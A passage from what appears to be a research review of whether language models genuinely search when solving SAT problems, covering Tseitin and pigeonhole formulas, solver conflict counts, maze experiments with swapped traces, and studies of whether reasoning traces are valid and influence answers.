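Restating the formula helps less when the clauses are shuffled, because the model's list would probably keep the shuffled order. Checking the trace is more useful, because it can separate misreading, where the model misquotes a clause, from failed reasoning, where it makes a wrong deduction from clauses it quoted correctly.

### Results for newer models

The seven models in the 2-SAT study were Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 3.1 32B, two versions of Phi-4-reasoning, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B. The study did not test any of the leading closed models. Llama, which is not a reasoning model, wrongly called 88.3% of the contradiction cycles satisfiable.

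Jiang and Zhai tested some newer models on a simpler problem. Their puzzles describe a line of people through comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask about the two people at the ends. Shuffling the comparisons changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which answered without extended reasoning, by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every comparison, for example to "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 11 points.

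They also sent the same prompt twice to measure random variation. GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time when the prompt was unchanged and 91.1% of the time after a shuffle, so most of its changed answers after shuffling were probably due to chance. A similar control would help interpret changed answers on SAT problems.

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 was almost unaffected by either change on puzzles with up to 1,024 people. At its highest reasoning setting, it answered 99.9% of the original puzzles and 99.4% of the altered ones correctly. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the altered versions, even though no answer was cut off. These largest puzzles also mixed the two phrasings differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

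These puzzles need no search. Only one comparison mentions the person at the front of the line, and it is enough to answer the question. A model that notices this only has to find that sentence and read it correctly; otherwise it has to follow a long chain of comparisons. GPT-5.4's results are therefore better evidence that reasoning helps a model handle changes in presentation than that the model searches reliably. Jiang and Zhai's Horn-rule test is closer to SAT, but it did not include GPT-5.4 or any model using extended reasoning.

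## Whether problems that are hard for solvers are hard for models

If a model searches, it should fail most often on the formulas that take the most searching. If it makes a fatal error at 1% of the contradictions it meets, it would complete a search with 33 contradictions about 72% of the time, but one with 113 only about 32% of the time. A model that answers from surface cues should do no worse on the formula that needs the longer search, if the two formulas look alike.

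Hazra and colleagues relied on a version of this argument when they wrote that "inherent problem hardness", as captured by the phase transition, explains the decline in models' accuracy better than size or depth alone. But results on random formulas can't establish this, because clause density and search cost change together. A model that searches but makes mistakes and a model that guesses from density would both do worst near the threshold.

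Distinguishing between the two explanations requires formulas that have nearly the same density but need very different amounts of search to solve. Proof theorists have studied families of such formulas for decades.

### Tseitin formulas and pigeonhole formulas

A Tseitin formula is built on a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each edge is a variable. Each vertex has a parity condition, which states whether the number of true edges meeting there must be odd or even. Every true edge touches two vertices, so the counts at all the vertices add up to an even number. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of vertices must have odd counts.

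The smallest useful example is a triangle with edges x, y and z, where every vertex must have an odd count. Two edges meet at each vertex, so exactly one of them must be true:

1. Vertex where x and y meet: (x or y) and (not x or not y)
2. Vertex where y and z meet: (y or z) and (not y or not z)
3. Vertex where x and z meet: (x or z) and (not x or not z)

Making x true forces y and z to be false, which violates (y or z). Making x false forces both to be true, which violates (not y or not z). This is a 2-SAT formula, so it is easy. When three edges meet at every vertex, each parity condition takes four clauses of three literals, which gives a 3-SAT formula.

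Anyone who notices the parity conditions can refute such a formula in one line by adding up the counts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that resolution has no rule for this kind of addition and has to simulate it in a very large number of steps. Resolution can combine the conditions for a group of vertices into one condition on the edges that leave the group, since the edges inside cancel out. But a parity condition on k edges takes 2^(k−1) clauses, which is 4 for three edges and 524,288 for twenty.

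The length of the refutation therefore depends on the shape of the graph. A ladder graph has two long rails joined by rungs. If we start at one end and add vertices one at a time, at most three edges leave the vertices added so far, so the intermediate conditions stay short and the refutation grows only in proportion to the ladder's length. In an expander graph, every group of up to half the vertices has many edges leaving it, roughly in proportion to the group's size. Any refutation must then include clauses with many literals, and theorists have proved that this makes it exponentially long. *Boolean Satisfiability Lecture 7* (Hirsch, 2026) goes through the proof. *Graph expansion, Tseitin formulas and resolution proofs for CSP* (Itsykson and Oparin, 2013) gives evidence that expansion is a good guide to the difficulty of Tseitin formulas in general.

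The pigeonhole formulas from the first section are a second hard family. They have a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. One clause per pigeon requires that pigeon to be in at least one hole, and a two-literal clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons prevents both pigeons from being in that hole. Four pigeons and three holes give 12 variables and 22 clauses. People refute these formulas by counting, which resolution also cannot do directly.

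### From clause count to proof length

Many SAT benchmarks measure difficulty by size. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on their puzzles fell as the number of clauses grew, with GPT-4o close to 50% at around 30 clauses. They concluded that their method could control difficulty effectively. In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) objected that size doesn't directly capture how hard an unsatisfiable formula is to refute. They proposed measuring difficulty by proof complexity instead, which is the length of the shortest refutation.

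A preliminary study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR tested models on Tseitin formulas, chains of implications and random 3-literal formulas. Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses but different structures could differ substantially in difficulty. Models often had a strong bias towards one answer that overall accuracy did not show.

Clause count is therefore not enough to predict how well models do, but this doesn't show that proof length explains the difference. According to Verma, the formulas in different families also varied in number of variables, clause length and input length. Any of these could have affected the models' performance.

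Verma's own experiment, from July 2026, controls for more of them. It compares Tseitin formulas on ladders with Tseitin formulas on random graphs that have three edges per vertex and are very likely to be expanders. An expander formula with 18 variables has 48 clauses (2.67 per variable), and its ladder counterpart has 16 variables and 40 clauses (2.5 per variable). No clause has more than three literals. The match isn't perfect, because only two edges meet at each corner of a ladder, which produces eight two-literal clauses.

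The table gives the median number of conflicts for Glucose, a CDCL solver. The ladders have two variables fewer than the column headings show.

| Formulas | 12 variables | 24 variables | 60 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseitin, expander | 28.5 | 113 | 5,550 |
| Tseitin, ladder | 8 | 33 | 117 |
| Random unsatisfiable, density 6 | 6.5 | 11 | 43.5 |
| Pigeonhole | 7 | 157 (30 variables) | 7,100 (56 variables) |

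At the largest size, the solver averaged 51 times as many conflicts on the expanders as on the ladders, and the ratios for five other solvers ranged from 32 to 227. The random formulas were the easiest of the unsatisfiable ones, though they were more than twice as dense as the expanders.

### Accuracy on expanders and ladders

Verma then gave 243 formulas to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, and asked only whether each was satisfiable. The set had 60 formulas of each kind, except for pigeonhole formulas, of which it had three. A response without a readable verdict counted as wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last row gives the difference in percentage points.

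| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random satisfiable, density 3 | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Random unsatisfiable, density 6 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Tseitin, expander | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Tseitin, ladder | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Two of the three models did better on the ladders, but Llama 4 did much worse. If the amount of search the solver needed determined accuracy, all three should have done better. The average gap was only +1.7 points because large gaps in opposite directions mostly canceled out. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right when the solver needed more conflicts, probably largely because the random formulas were easy for the solver and the models almost always got them wrong.

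Density doesn't explain the results either. Llama 4 called every satisfiable random formula satisfiable, but it also called every unsatisfiable random formula with density 6 satisfiable. A model that took high density as a sign of unsatisfiability would have done best on the density-6 formulas. Llama 4 did call about half of the expander formulas unsatisfiable, so something about them changed its answer. This may have been their appearance, since their clauses come in groups of four that contain the same three variables with different signs.

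The experiment can't test this possibility because every Tseitin formula in it was unsatisfiable. A satisfiable counterpart is easy to make by changing the condition at one vertex. In the triangle, if the number of true edges must be even at the vertex where x and z meet, then making x and z true and y false satisfies every clause. The graph and the number of clauses stay the same, so a model that reacted to how the formulas look would treat both versions alike.

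The accuracy results are weaker evidence against search than the 51-fold difference suggests. That difference appears at about 60 variables, but the models received formulas with roughly 12 to 30, where the expanders caused only about three and a half times as many conflicts as the ladders. Even this smaller difference could produce a large gap in accuracy. The example at the start of this section used the solver's medians at 24 variables, 113 and 33 contradictions, and an error rate of 1% produced a gap of 40 points. With an error rate of 0.1%, the gap would be only about 7 points, which a test with 60 formulas of each kind could easily fail to detect.

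Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas can also stay high when the model makes serious mistakes in long searches, because abandoning a branch too early doesn't change the answer. The answer is wrong only if the model accepts an assignment that violates a clause, or stops searching and guesses "satisfiable".

The choice of models limits the result even more. None of the three is a reasoning model, and Hazra and colleagues had already concluded that models without long traces do not search. Their accuracy was therefore unlikely to track how much work a solver does, as both sides of the dispute could have predicted. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, does reason at length, but Verma left it out of the main results because it gave no readable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas. Including it would have raised the average gap only to +2.5 points. Mistral also failed to give a verdict on 58% of the satisfiable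 formulas. It was right on about nine in ten of those it did answer, so its low score on satisfiable formulas comes mostly from not finishing.

### Renamed pigeonhole formulas

Llama 3.3 answered correctly on all the pigeonhole formulas, which are very hard for resolution, so it might have used the counting argument. Verma tested this with five pigeonhole formulas, from four pigeons in three holes to eight in seven. Each was given in its standard form and in 15 versions with the variables renamed and the clauses and literals shuffled. These changes don't affect the answer or the length of the shortest refutation.

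Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions of the pigeonhole problem right but only 5 of the 75 altered ones. A model that understood why the pigeons cannot fit should have done better, although the shuffling makes the argument harder to spot. In the standard form, each pigeon's variables have consecutive numbers, so the pattern is obvious. Llama 3.3 probably relied on that layout, or on having seen the standard formula in training.

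Verma also gave the model 48 satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole formulas, to check whether it was merely recognizing a template. It wrongly called nine of them unsatisfiable, compared with one of 48 random formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance had some effect, but a model that answered "unsatisfiable" to anything resembling a pigeonhole formula would have got most of them wrong. Perhaps the template it recognized was quite specific.

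Llama 4's accuracy hardly changed, but it could not have fallen, because the model got none of the standard versions right. It got 5 of the 75 altered ones right.

### Whether models write more when the search is harder

A model might do more work on hard formulas even if its answers don't improve. The number of tokens it writes is a rough measure of that work, but a more objective one than the decision counts that Zhang and colleagues asked models to report. Verma found no consistent sign of extra work. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on the expanders and 557 on the ladders, and Llama 4 wrote fewer on the expanders than on the ladders.

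The more relevant results come from a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. If the length of its traces were proportional to the number of conflicts the solver met, its traces for the expanders would have been over three times as long as those for the ladders. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median trace length was 8,385 tokens on the expanders and 9,998 on the ladders. Among the expander formulas, traces were longer when the solver met more conflicts, but this correlation vanished once Verma controlled for formula length.

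With twice the token limit and a new set of larger formulas, the order reversed, with medians of 19,976 tokens on the expanders and 17,889 on the ladders. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The medians leave out responses that reached the limit, which are the longest traces.

Nemotron wrote the most on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest for the solver. With the lower limit, all 28 of its responses that gave a verdict on these formulas reached the limit, and only one was right. Nemotron may have written so much because it had more clauses to check. A random formula with 24 variables and a density of 6 has 144 clauses, compared with 64 for an expander formula of that size. A conflict count leaves out the work of reading clauses and propagating values, which a solver does very quickly but a model has to write out or do internally.

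Earlier evidence seemed to favor the search view. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 logic puzzles about who lives in which house and what each person drinks, owns and so on. Each puzzle has one solution and the model must fill in the whole grid, so it is far less likely to guess correctly than on a yes-or-no question. Most models struggled on puzzles where the Z3 solver hit more than 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its output levelled off above 30.

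We would expect this pattern from a model that searches up to some limit. But larger grids, which tend to cause more conflicts, also have more cells to fill in and more clues to read. The number of possible grids ranges from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10¹⁷ for the largest. Size therefore creates the same problem here as density does in random SAT. Each grid size has 40 puzzles, so Lin and colleagues could compare puzzles of the same size with different numbers of conflicts.

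Two studies of small transformers show that search-like text can vary in length for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained transformers on traces of A*, an algorithm that finds short paths through mazes, so the amount of search each maze needed was known exactly. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the model's trace only loosely followed the length of the real search. The two matched in a few cases, which were the closest to the training mazes, and Palod attributed the match to approximate recall. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 in one such unfamiliar setting. These networks had learned to imitate a search, so their behavior on unfamiliar mazes is weak evidence of what a large model learns from reinforcement learning.

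R1 wrote more on harder random formulas, which is compatible with all of this because those formulas were also longer. R1 may still have searched more where the problem required it, but testing that would require formulas of equal length. Verma tried a smaller model trained to imitate R1, but it gave no verdict on 72.8% of the formulas, so there is no comparable result for R1 or models trained to imitate it.

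### Whether a solver's cost is the right measure

Verma concludes that difficulty depends on both the formula and the solver, so a formula that is hard for CDCL need not be hard for a model. Difficulty also varies between solvers. At about 48 variables, one solver had 19 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, while another had 112 times as many. Nordström (2015) also points out that solvers sometimes perform worse than proof complexity suggests they could.

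A model might also search in a way that no CDCL solver does, for instance by repairing a full assignment. Difficulty would then depend on how many solutions there are and how easily small changes lead to them. *SATURN* goes further and argues that a solver's phase transition is hardly visible in step-by-step reasoning like a person's. It estimates difficulty from the expected number of solutions, which it calculates using only clause length and the numbers of clauses and variables. This estimate would be about the same for an expander formula and a ladder formula of the same size, so it cannot explain why one is harder than the other for a solver or a model.

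A model could also avoid search altogether. If it detected the parity conditions in Tseitin formulas, it could add them up and refute a formula built on an expander graph as easily as one built on a ladder. Its accuracy and token use would then be the same on both, but not because of pattern matching. Finding no difference is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't reasoning. If a model consistently did worse or used more tokens on the formulas that are harder for solvers, that would be fairly good evidence of search, provided that a visible feature, such as the ladders' two-literal clauses, did not cause the difference.

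Testing a reasoning model on larger expander formulas could distinguish these possibilities. With 60 variables, a typical Glucose run has 5,550 conflicts. Even at 30 tokens per conflict, writing it out would take 166,500 tokens, about five times Nemotron's higher limit. If a model correctly separated satisfiable from unsatisfiable expanders of this size in a much shorter trace, it would almost certainly not be writing out a CDCL search. Its trace might contain the parity argument, which a reader could check for validity.

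## Whether the written steps are valid and affect the answer

A correct search trace can have no influence on the answer, and a faulty one can determine it. Researchers can test validity by checking the steps against the problem. To test influence, they have to change the trace, or the traces a model learns from, and see whether the answers change. For instance, hand annotation of R1's traces revealed errors but could not show how much R1's answers depended on the traces.

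### Mazes with the wrong traces

*Beyond Semantics* provides the best evidence that traces can help without being valid. Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through 30 × 30 grids. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of A\* search and a correct path. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. The trace records every cell that A\* adds to the list or finishes with, so a program can check whether a network's trace follows the algorithm's rules.

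For a second training set, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path, but its trace described the search of a different maze with a different start and goal. A third set had no traces. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each network, trained on 500,000 examples, gave a legal path to the goal.

| Training examples | Loop-free mazes | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
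|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically began exploring from a cell that was not the start. On loop-free mazes they still did as well as the networks trained on correct traces, and far better than the network trained without traces. On random walls and caves, swapping the traces improved results a great deal.

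The networks trained on correct traces also sometimes gave a legal path after an invalid trace. On mazes like those in training, about 2% of the correct answers for loop-free mazes and 19% for mazes with random walls followed an invalid trace. This became more common as the mazes got harder. In a separate test with fewer training examples, the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on those that needed the longest searches.

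Swapping only some of the traces did more harm than swapping all. With 50,000 loop-free examples, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. When all were swapped, accuracy rose back to at least the level reached with correct traces. The researchers concluded from this U-shaped curve that consistency matters more than meaning. This may be because a network can learn to use traces that always describe the current maze, or to ignore the content of traces that never do, but neither approach is reliable when the two kinds are mixed.

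Part of the swapped networks' advantage may come from writing fewer malformed traces. Across the five test sets, 31% of the traces from the random-walls network trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% after training on swapped traces. The researchers also note that networks often kept writing until they ran out of space. A network can lose its place in the trace when it has to follow an unfamiliar maze. It has less to get wrong before it reaches the answer if it writes out a search of some other maze instead.

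### Larger models and longer problems

The same researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They describe the results as largely consistent with the first experiment, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy on loop-free mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%. On mazes with long corridors, only the correct traces helped. The model scored 99.3% with them, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone. On caves, training with either kind of trace led to lower accuracy than training on paths alone.

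*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up that Palod and Kambhampati co-wrote, also gives content a larger role. The researchers trained networks of 124 million parameters on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem states how some quantities depend on others, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in a manatee, and asks for one of them. A program identifies which quantities each step should use. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22. Always answering 0 would be correct about 15% of the time. Training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

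| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The network trained on swapped traces scored 81.7%, lower than the one trained without traces. Most of its successes were on short problems, and on long ones it barely beat the score for always answering 0. Swapped traces therefore didn't help here, although they helped greatly in the mazes, and nobody has explained the difference.

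Puduppully and colleagues put more weight on the scrambled traces, none of which passed the checker. Scrambling the first 10% of each trace did not hurt performance, and even the network trained with 30% scrambled did far better on 15-operation problems than the one trained without traces. This shows that an invalid trace can be useful. However, the scrambled block kept all the names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact. The checker rejects a whole trace for one bad passage, so these networks could have relied on the meaningful part.

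Even the network trained only on correct traces sometimes gave a right answer after an invalid trace. Such cases made up 0.5% of its correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Of the 750 such traces at 23 operations, the checker could not parse 352, and 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. Some of these wrong quantities are harmless because they happen to equal the right ones. For example, if a step should add the number of salivary glands but adds the number of manatees, and both are 21, the checker rejects the step although the sum is right.

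The researchers also tested whether traces without unnecessary steps are a sign of planning, as earlier work on these problems had claimed. In training, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain, so a network could leave out irrelevant steps just by working toward that quantity. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more distractions. They concluded that a lack of unnecessary steps does not by itself establish planning, because on the usual questions a network could also avoid them by always working toward the last quantity. Even with the new questions, though, more than 90% of the correct traces had no unnecessary steps, and a network that always worked toward the last quantity could rarely have produced such traces.

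Extra text could also help by giving a model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports evidence against this explanation for existing language models. It compares shorter and longer answers that the same model wrote to the same question using the same plan. Across 25 models, the extra length made almost no difference for those that developers had trained independently to reason. Where it did help, the gain was associated with text that checked the work. When the researchers hid all the numbers in the reasoning traces for arithmetic problems, longer traces helped more, but filler of the same length provided none of the benefit.

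### The argument over what traces mean

In a position paper presented at ICML in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from the maze results that people should not use a trace to decide whether to trust an answer. They accept that some traces may contain readable reasoning, but think this may be an accidental result of imitation that disappears as developers reward only final answers. They suggest that a trace's tokens act as an addition to the prompt, and can help the model even if they make no sense to a reader.

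They cite two studies of how people use traces. In one, showing people a trace or its summary made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. In the other, smaller models trained on R1's long traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. Both results are good reasons to be cautious about persuasive text, but they are weaker evidence on whether the text records a search, since a solver's log is valid but also hard to read.

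*State over Tokens* (2025) offers another account, in which the tokens store the state of a computation from one step of the network to the next. A reader who takes them as English may misunderstand what they store. In the network that Pan and colleagues built to run DPLL, the stored state matches the readable meaning, because each token for a literal records a value that later steps use. Neither account therefore rules out search, but both leave open whether the tokens in R1's text work this way.

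The maze experiments used small networks trained on one task, and all the researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further, saying that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". He pointed to the reasoning the company had published for its 2026 proof about the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. But that text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Readers can use it to check that the argument is sound, but not to learn what the original trace contained.

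Kambhampati and colleagues chose small networks partly because nobody can check R1's pages of prose mechanically. This is less of an obstacle for SAT, because the clauses are explicit and a program could check each deduction once it had extracted it from the text. Their general argument is also weaker for SAT. Imitation might produce a single valid deduction by accident, but it would be very unlikely to produce long valid searches on many new formulas. The networks that Pan and colleagues trained on DPLL runs wrote such searches, so small networks can be evidence for either side.

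### Whether reinforcement learning makes steps more valid

Hazra and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning favors correct steps because faulty ones tend to lead to wrong answers. *Beyond Semantics* includes a direct test, in which the researchers trained their maze networks further, rewarding correct paths and ignoring the traces. As Hazra and colleagues would expect, the network trained on correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% in the loop-free case, and the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%.

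With random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all mazes, correct paths with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%, while correct paths with invalid traces rose from about 11% to 50% and accounted for the whole improvement. The swapped network for loop-free mazes reached 99.5% accuracy without ever writing a valid trace. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make valid steps more common or raise accuracy without them, depending on what the network already does.

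Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy to about the same level whether its earlier training examples were correct or contained errors. They first trained OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, on worked school mathematics problems into which they had inserted realistic errors. When every example contained an error, the model's accuracy after this stage was 13.8%, compared with 43.6% when the examples were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60% in both cases. These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts gives the right answer, so they do not show whether the steps also became valid.

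After training on only eight three-line examples containing wrong sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", the model reached 69.3% with reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% without any examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from the examples and learns to reason through reinforcement learning. The gain over no examples is large, but smaller differences are less certain, because eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums should be better.

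### How wrong SAT traces differ from right ones

*The Tell-Tale Trace*, by Sourav and Balwani, is the most detailed comparison of traces for SAT. Sourav and Balwani do not assume that a trace reflects the model's internal computation. They used a program to sort each sentence by its apparent function, such as assigning a value, checking clauses or backtracking. They then measured how often each function occurred, how repetitive the sequence was, and how much the function of the next sentence tended to vary.

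The researchers first compared 105 cases in which Llama 3 8B failed on a satisfiable formula and Qwen3-14B solved it under the same prompt. The failed traces were shorter, at 40 sentences compared with 60, and 61% of their sentences checked clauses, compared with 49% in the successful traces. They were also more repetitive and less varied, and turned to the final answer earlier, but they mentioned about as many clauses as the successful traces. The researchers call this "premature verification collapse", meaning that the model settles into repeated checking before it has explored enough.

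Much of the difference may simply be between Llama and Qwen. Among traces from the same model on the same formulas, wrong ones were slightly less varied than right ones for Llama 3 8B, but more varied for Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2. Wrong traces contained more backtracking in all three models. In Llama 3 70B, for example, backtracking made up 1.8% of the sentences in wrong traces and 0.6% in right ones. A model may backtrack more because it has run into trouble, so this does not show that backtracking is harmful, but it is another reason not to take such sentences as a sign of successful search.

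On unsatisfiable formulas, the main difference was that Llama and OLMo traces that wrongly ended in "satisfiable" contained less search for contradictions. The Qwen models solved nearly all of these formulas, so not all language models fail this way.

A trace that ends in "unsatisfiable" will naturally mention contradictions, so the researchers repeated the comparison without the features tied to the answer. They could still tell wrong traces from right ones fairly well. Given one wrong and one right trace chosen at random, their score ranked the pair correctly 80% of the time for both Llama models and 91% for OLMo. But when they used only the text before the model committed to an answer, the figures fell to between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from the search itself and how much from the way the model concludes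 its argument.

The researchers meant to test this diagnosis with the prompt that raised Llama 3 70B from 13.3% to 85.0% on unsatisfiable formulas. They report no test of the prompt on satisfiable formulas, and its wording partly gave away the answer. In it, they told the model that it had previously answered "SAT", warned it not to look only for another satisfying assignment, and added that the formula "may be UNSAT".

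The comparison prompt only told the model that its previous answer "may be incorrect" and asked it to try again. The percentages fit a set of 60 cases, of which the model had originally got 8 right and 52 wrong. After the plain retry it got 6 right, all from among the 52, so it seems to have abandoned all 8 of its correct verdicts. Verdicts that change so easily probably did not rest on a completed refutation. The proof-search prompt corrected 44 of the 52 and kept 7 of the 8, but it was also longer and more detailed than the retry prompt, so the improvement could have several causes.

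### Proofs that a program can check

Researchers can avoid interpreting prose by having a model write its argument in a form that a program can verify. Arkoudas and Batzoglou did this with 24 models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. In their benchmark, ProofGrid, models write proofs, find errors in them and fill in missing steps, using a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The checker tolerates small errors of form and identifies the first real mistake.

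Models with similar scores on final answers differed widely when they had to write proofs. On MATH500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On proofs in simple propositional logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 94% and DeepSeek 49%. Part of this gap may reflect how well each model handles the new notation. Still, Gemini usually wrote valid proofs, and the other two models' scores show that good answers don't guarantee this ability. On a harder set of proofs, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%.

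Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often made a faulty inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it by itself, so they evidently had some ability to apply the rule they broke. A sceptic could say the models wrote what usually comes next in a proof, while a defender could say they lost track in a long argument. In either case, a model that can judge a single step may still take invalid steps when it searches.

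ProofGrid leaves out SAT because a model with tools could pass the problem to a solver. Its method would still work well for unsatisfiable formulas when models have no tools, because a model could write its refutation as a series of resolution steps and a program could check them. SATBench had to rely on GPT-4o to judge whether an explanation was acceptable, which is a much weaker test.

AI systems have since produced much longer machine-checked proofs, including the Lean proofs of the refutation of ETH. These proofs are valid however they were found. But a model that works with a proof checker can discard its failed attempts, so a finished proof does not show how reliable the model's unaided steps were.

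### Habits that go with correct answers

If R1's habit of correcting itself explains its success, models should be right more often when they do so. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for such links in 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed any of nine habits, and the researchers calculated what they call the lift of a habit b:

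$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often than comparable standard models. In the text-only tasks, self-correction was associated with a 12.4-point lift in accuracy, considering alternatives with a 1.0-point lift, and expressing doubt with a 13.9-point drop. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts, at 79.6 points. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training has increased the habits that make a trace look thoughtful rather than those most closely tied to being right.

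The figure for confidence is suspiciously high. Traces labelled as having this habit were correct 99.6% of the time, and traces labelled as lacking it were correct 20.0% of the time. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it could easily have judged a confident trace to be overconfident because its answer was wrong. Agreement among several such judges does not remove this problem if they are all given the answer.

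The low values for the other habits are also easy to misread, because models express doubt and try alternatives more on hard questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces for the same problem. In the reasoning version of the model, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without it, compared with 8 points in the standard version. Doubt made almost no difference in the reasoning version. Among traces with at least one detected failure, the gap for self-correction was larger, at 39 points.

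This suggests that reasoning models do something useful when they revise their work, at least in mathematics. But it is only a correlation, and a model may correct itself successfully because it was already close to the solution. In SAT, however, a solver must often backtrack even if it has made no mistake, because its first choice was only a guess. Counting corrections doesn't separate this kind of backtracking from the repair of a misread clause.

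### Changing or removing single steps

A first check is whether the answer can be derived from the trace. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), readers examined 697 traces with wrong answers to problems that involved counting. In 434 of them, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In some traces, the model described the task without doing any arithmetic, and in others it confirmed a number it had stated before it began to count. On problems beyond the models' usual capacity, 30 of the 80 traces with correct answers also lacked a completed count. But some companies show only a summary of the trace, so the missing work may have been in the part readers couldn't see.

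Editing a trace tests more directly whether it affects the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using questions the models had answered correctly from several paragraphs of text. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made between 40% and 64% of the final answers wrong, although the models could still read all the evidence. In roughly 28% to 42% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting a step made only 5% to 16% of the answers wrong.

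The final answer clearly depended on the trace, but perhaps mostly on the place where the trace stated the answer. The SAT equivalent would be changing the satisfying assignment at the end of the trace and finding that the model copied the altered values. Testing whether the model was searching would require changing an earlier value and checking whether the later deductions changed accordingly. R1's use of an outdated value for variable 3 looks like an accidental case of this, but it comes from one trace, and nobody altered the value to check.

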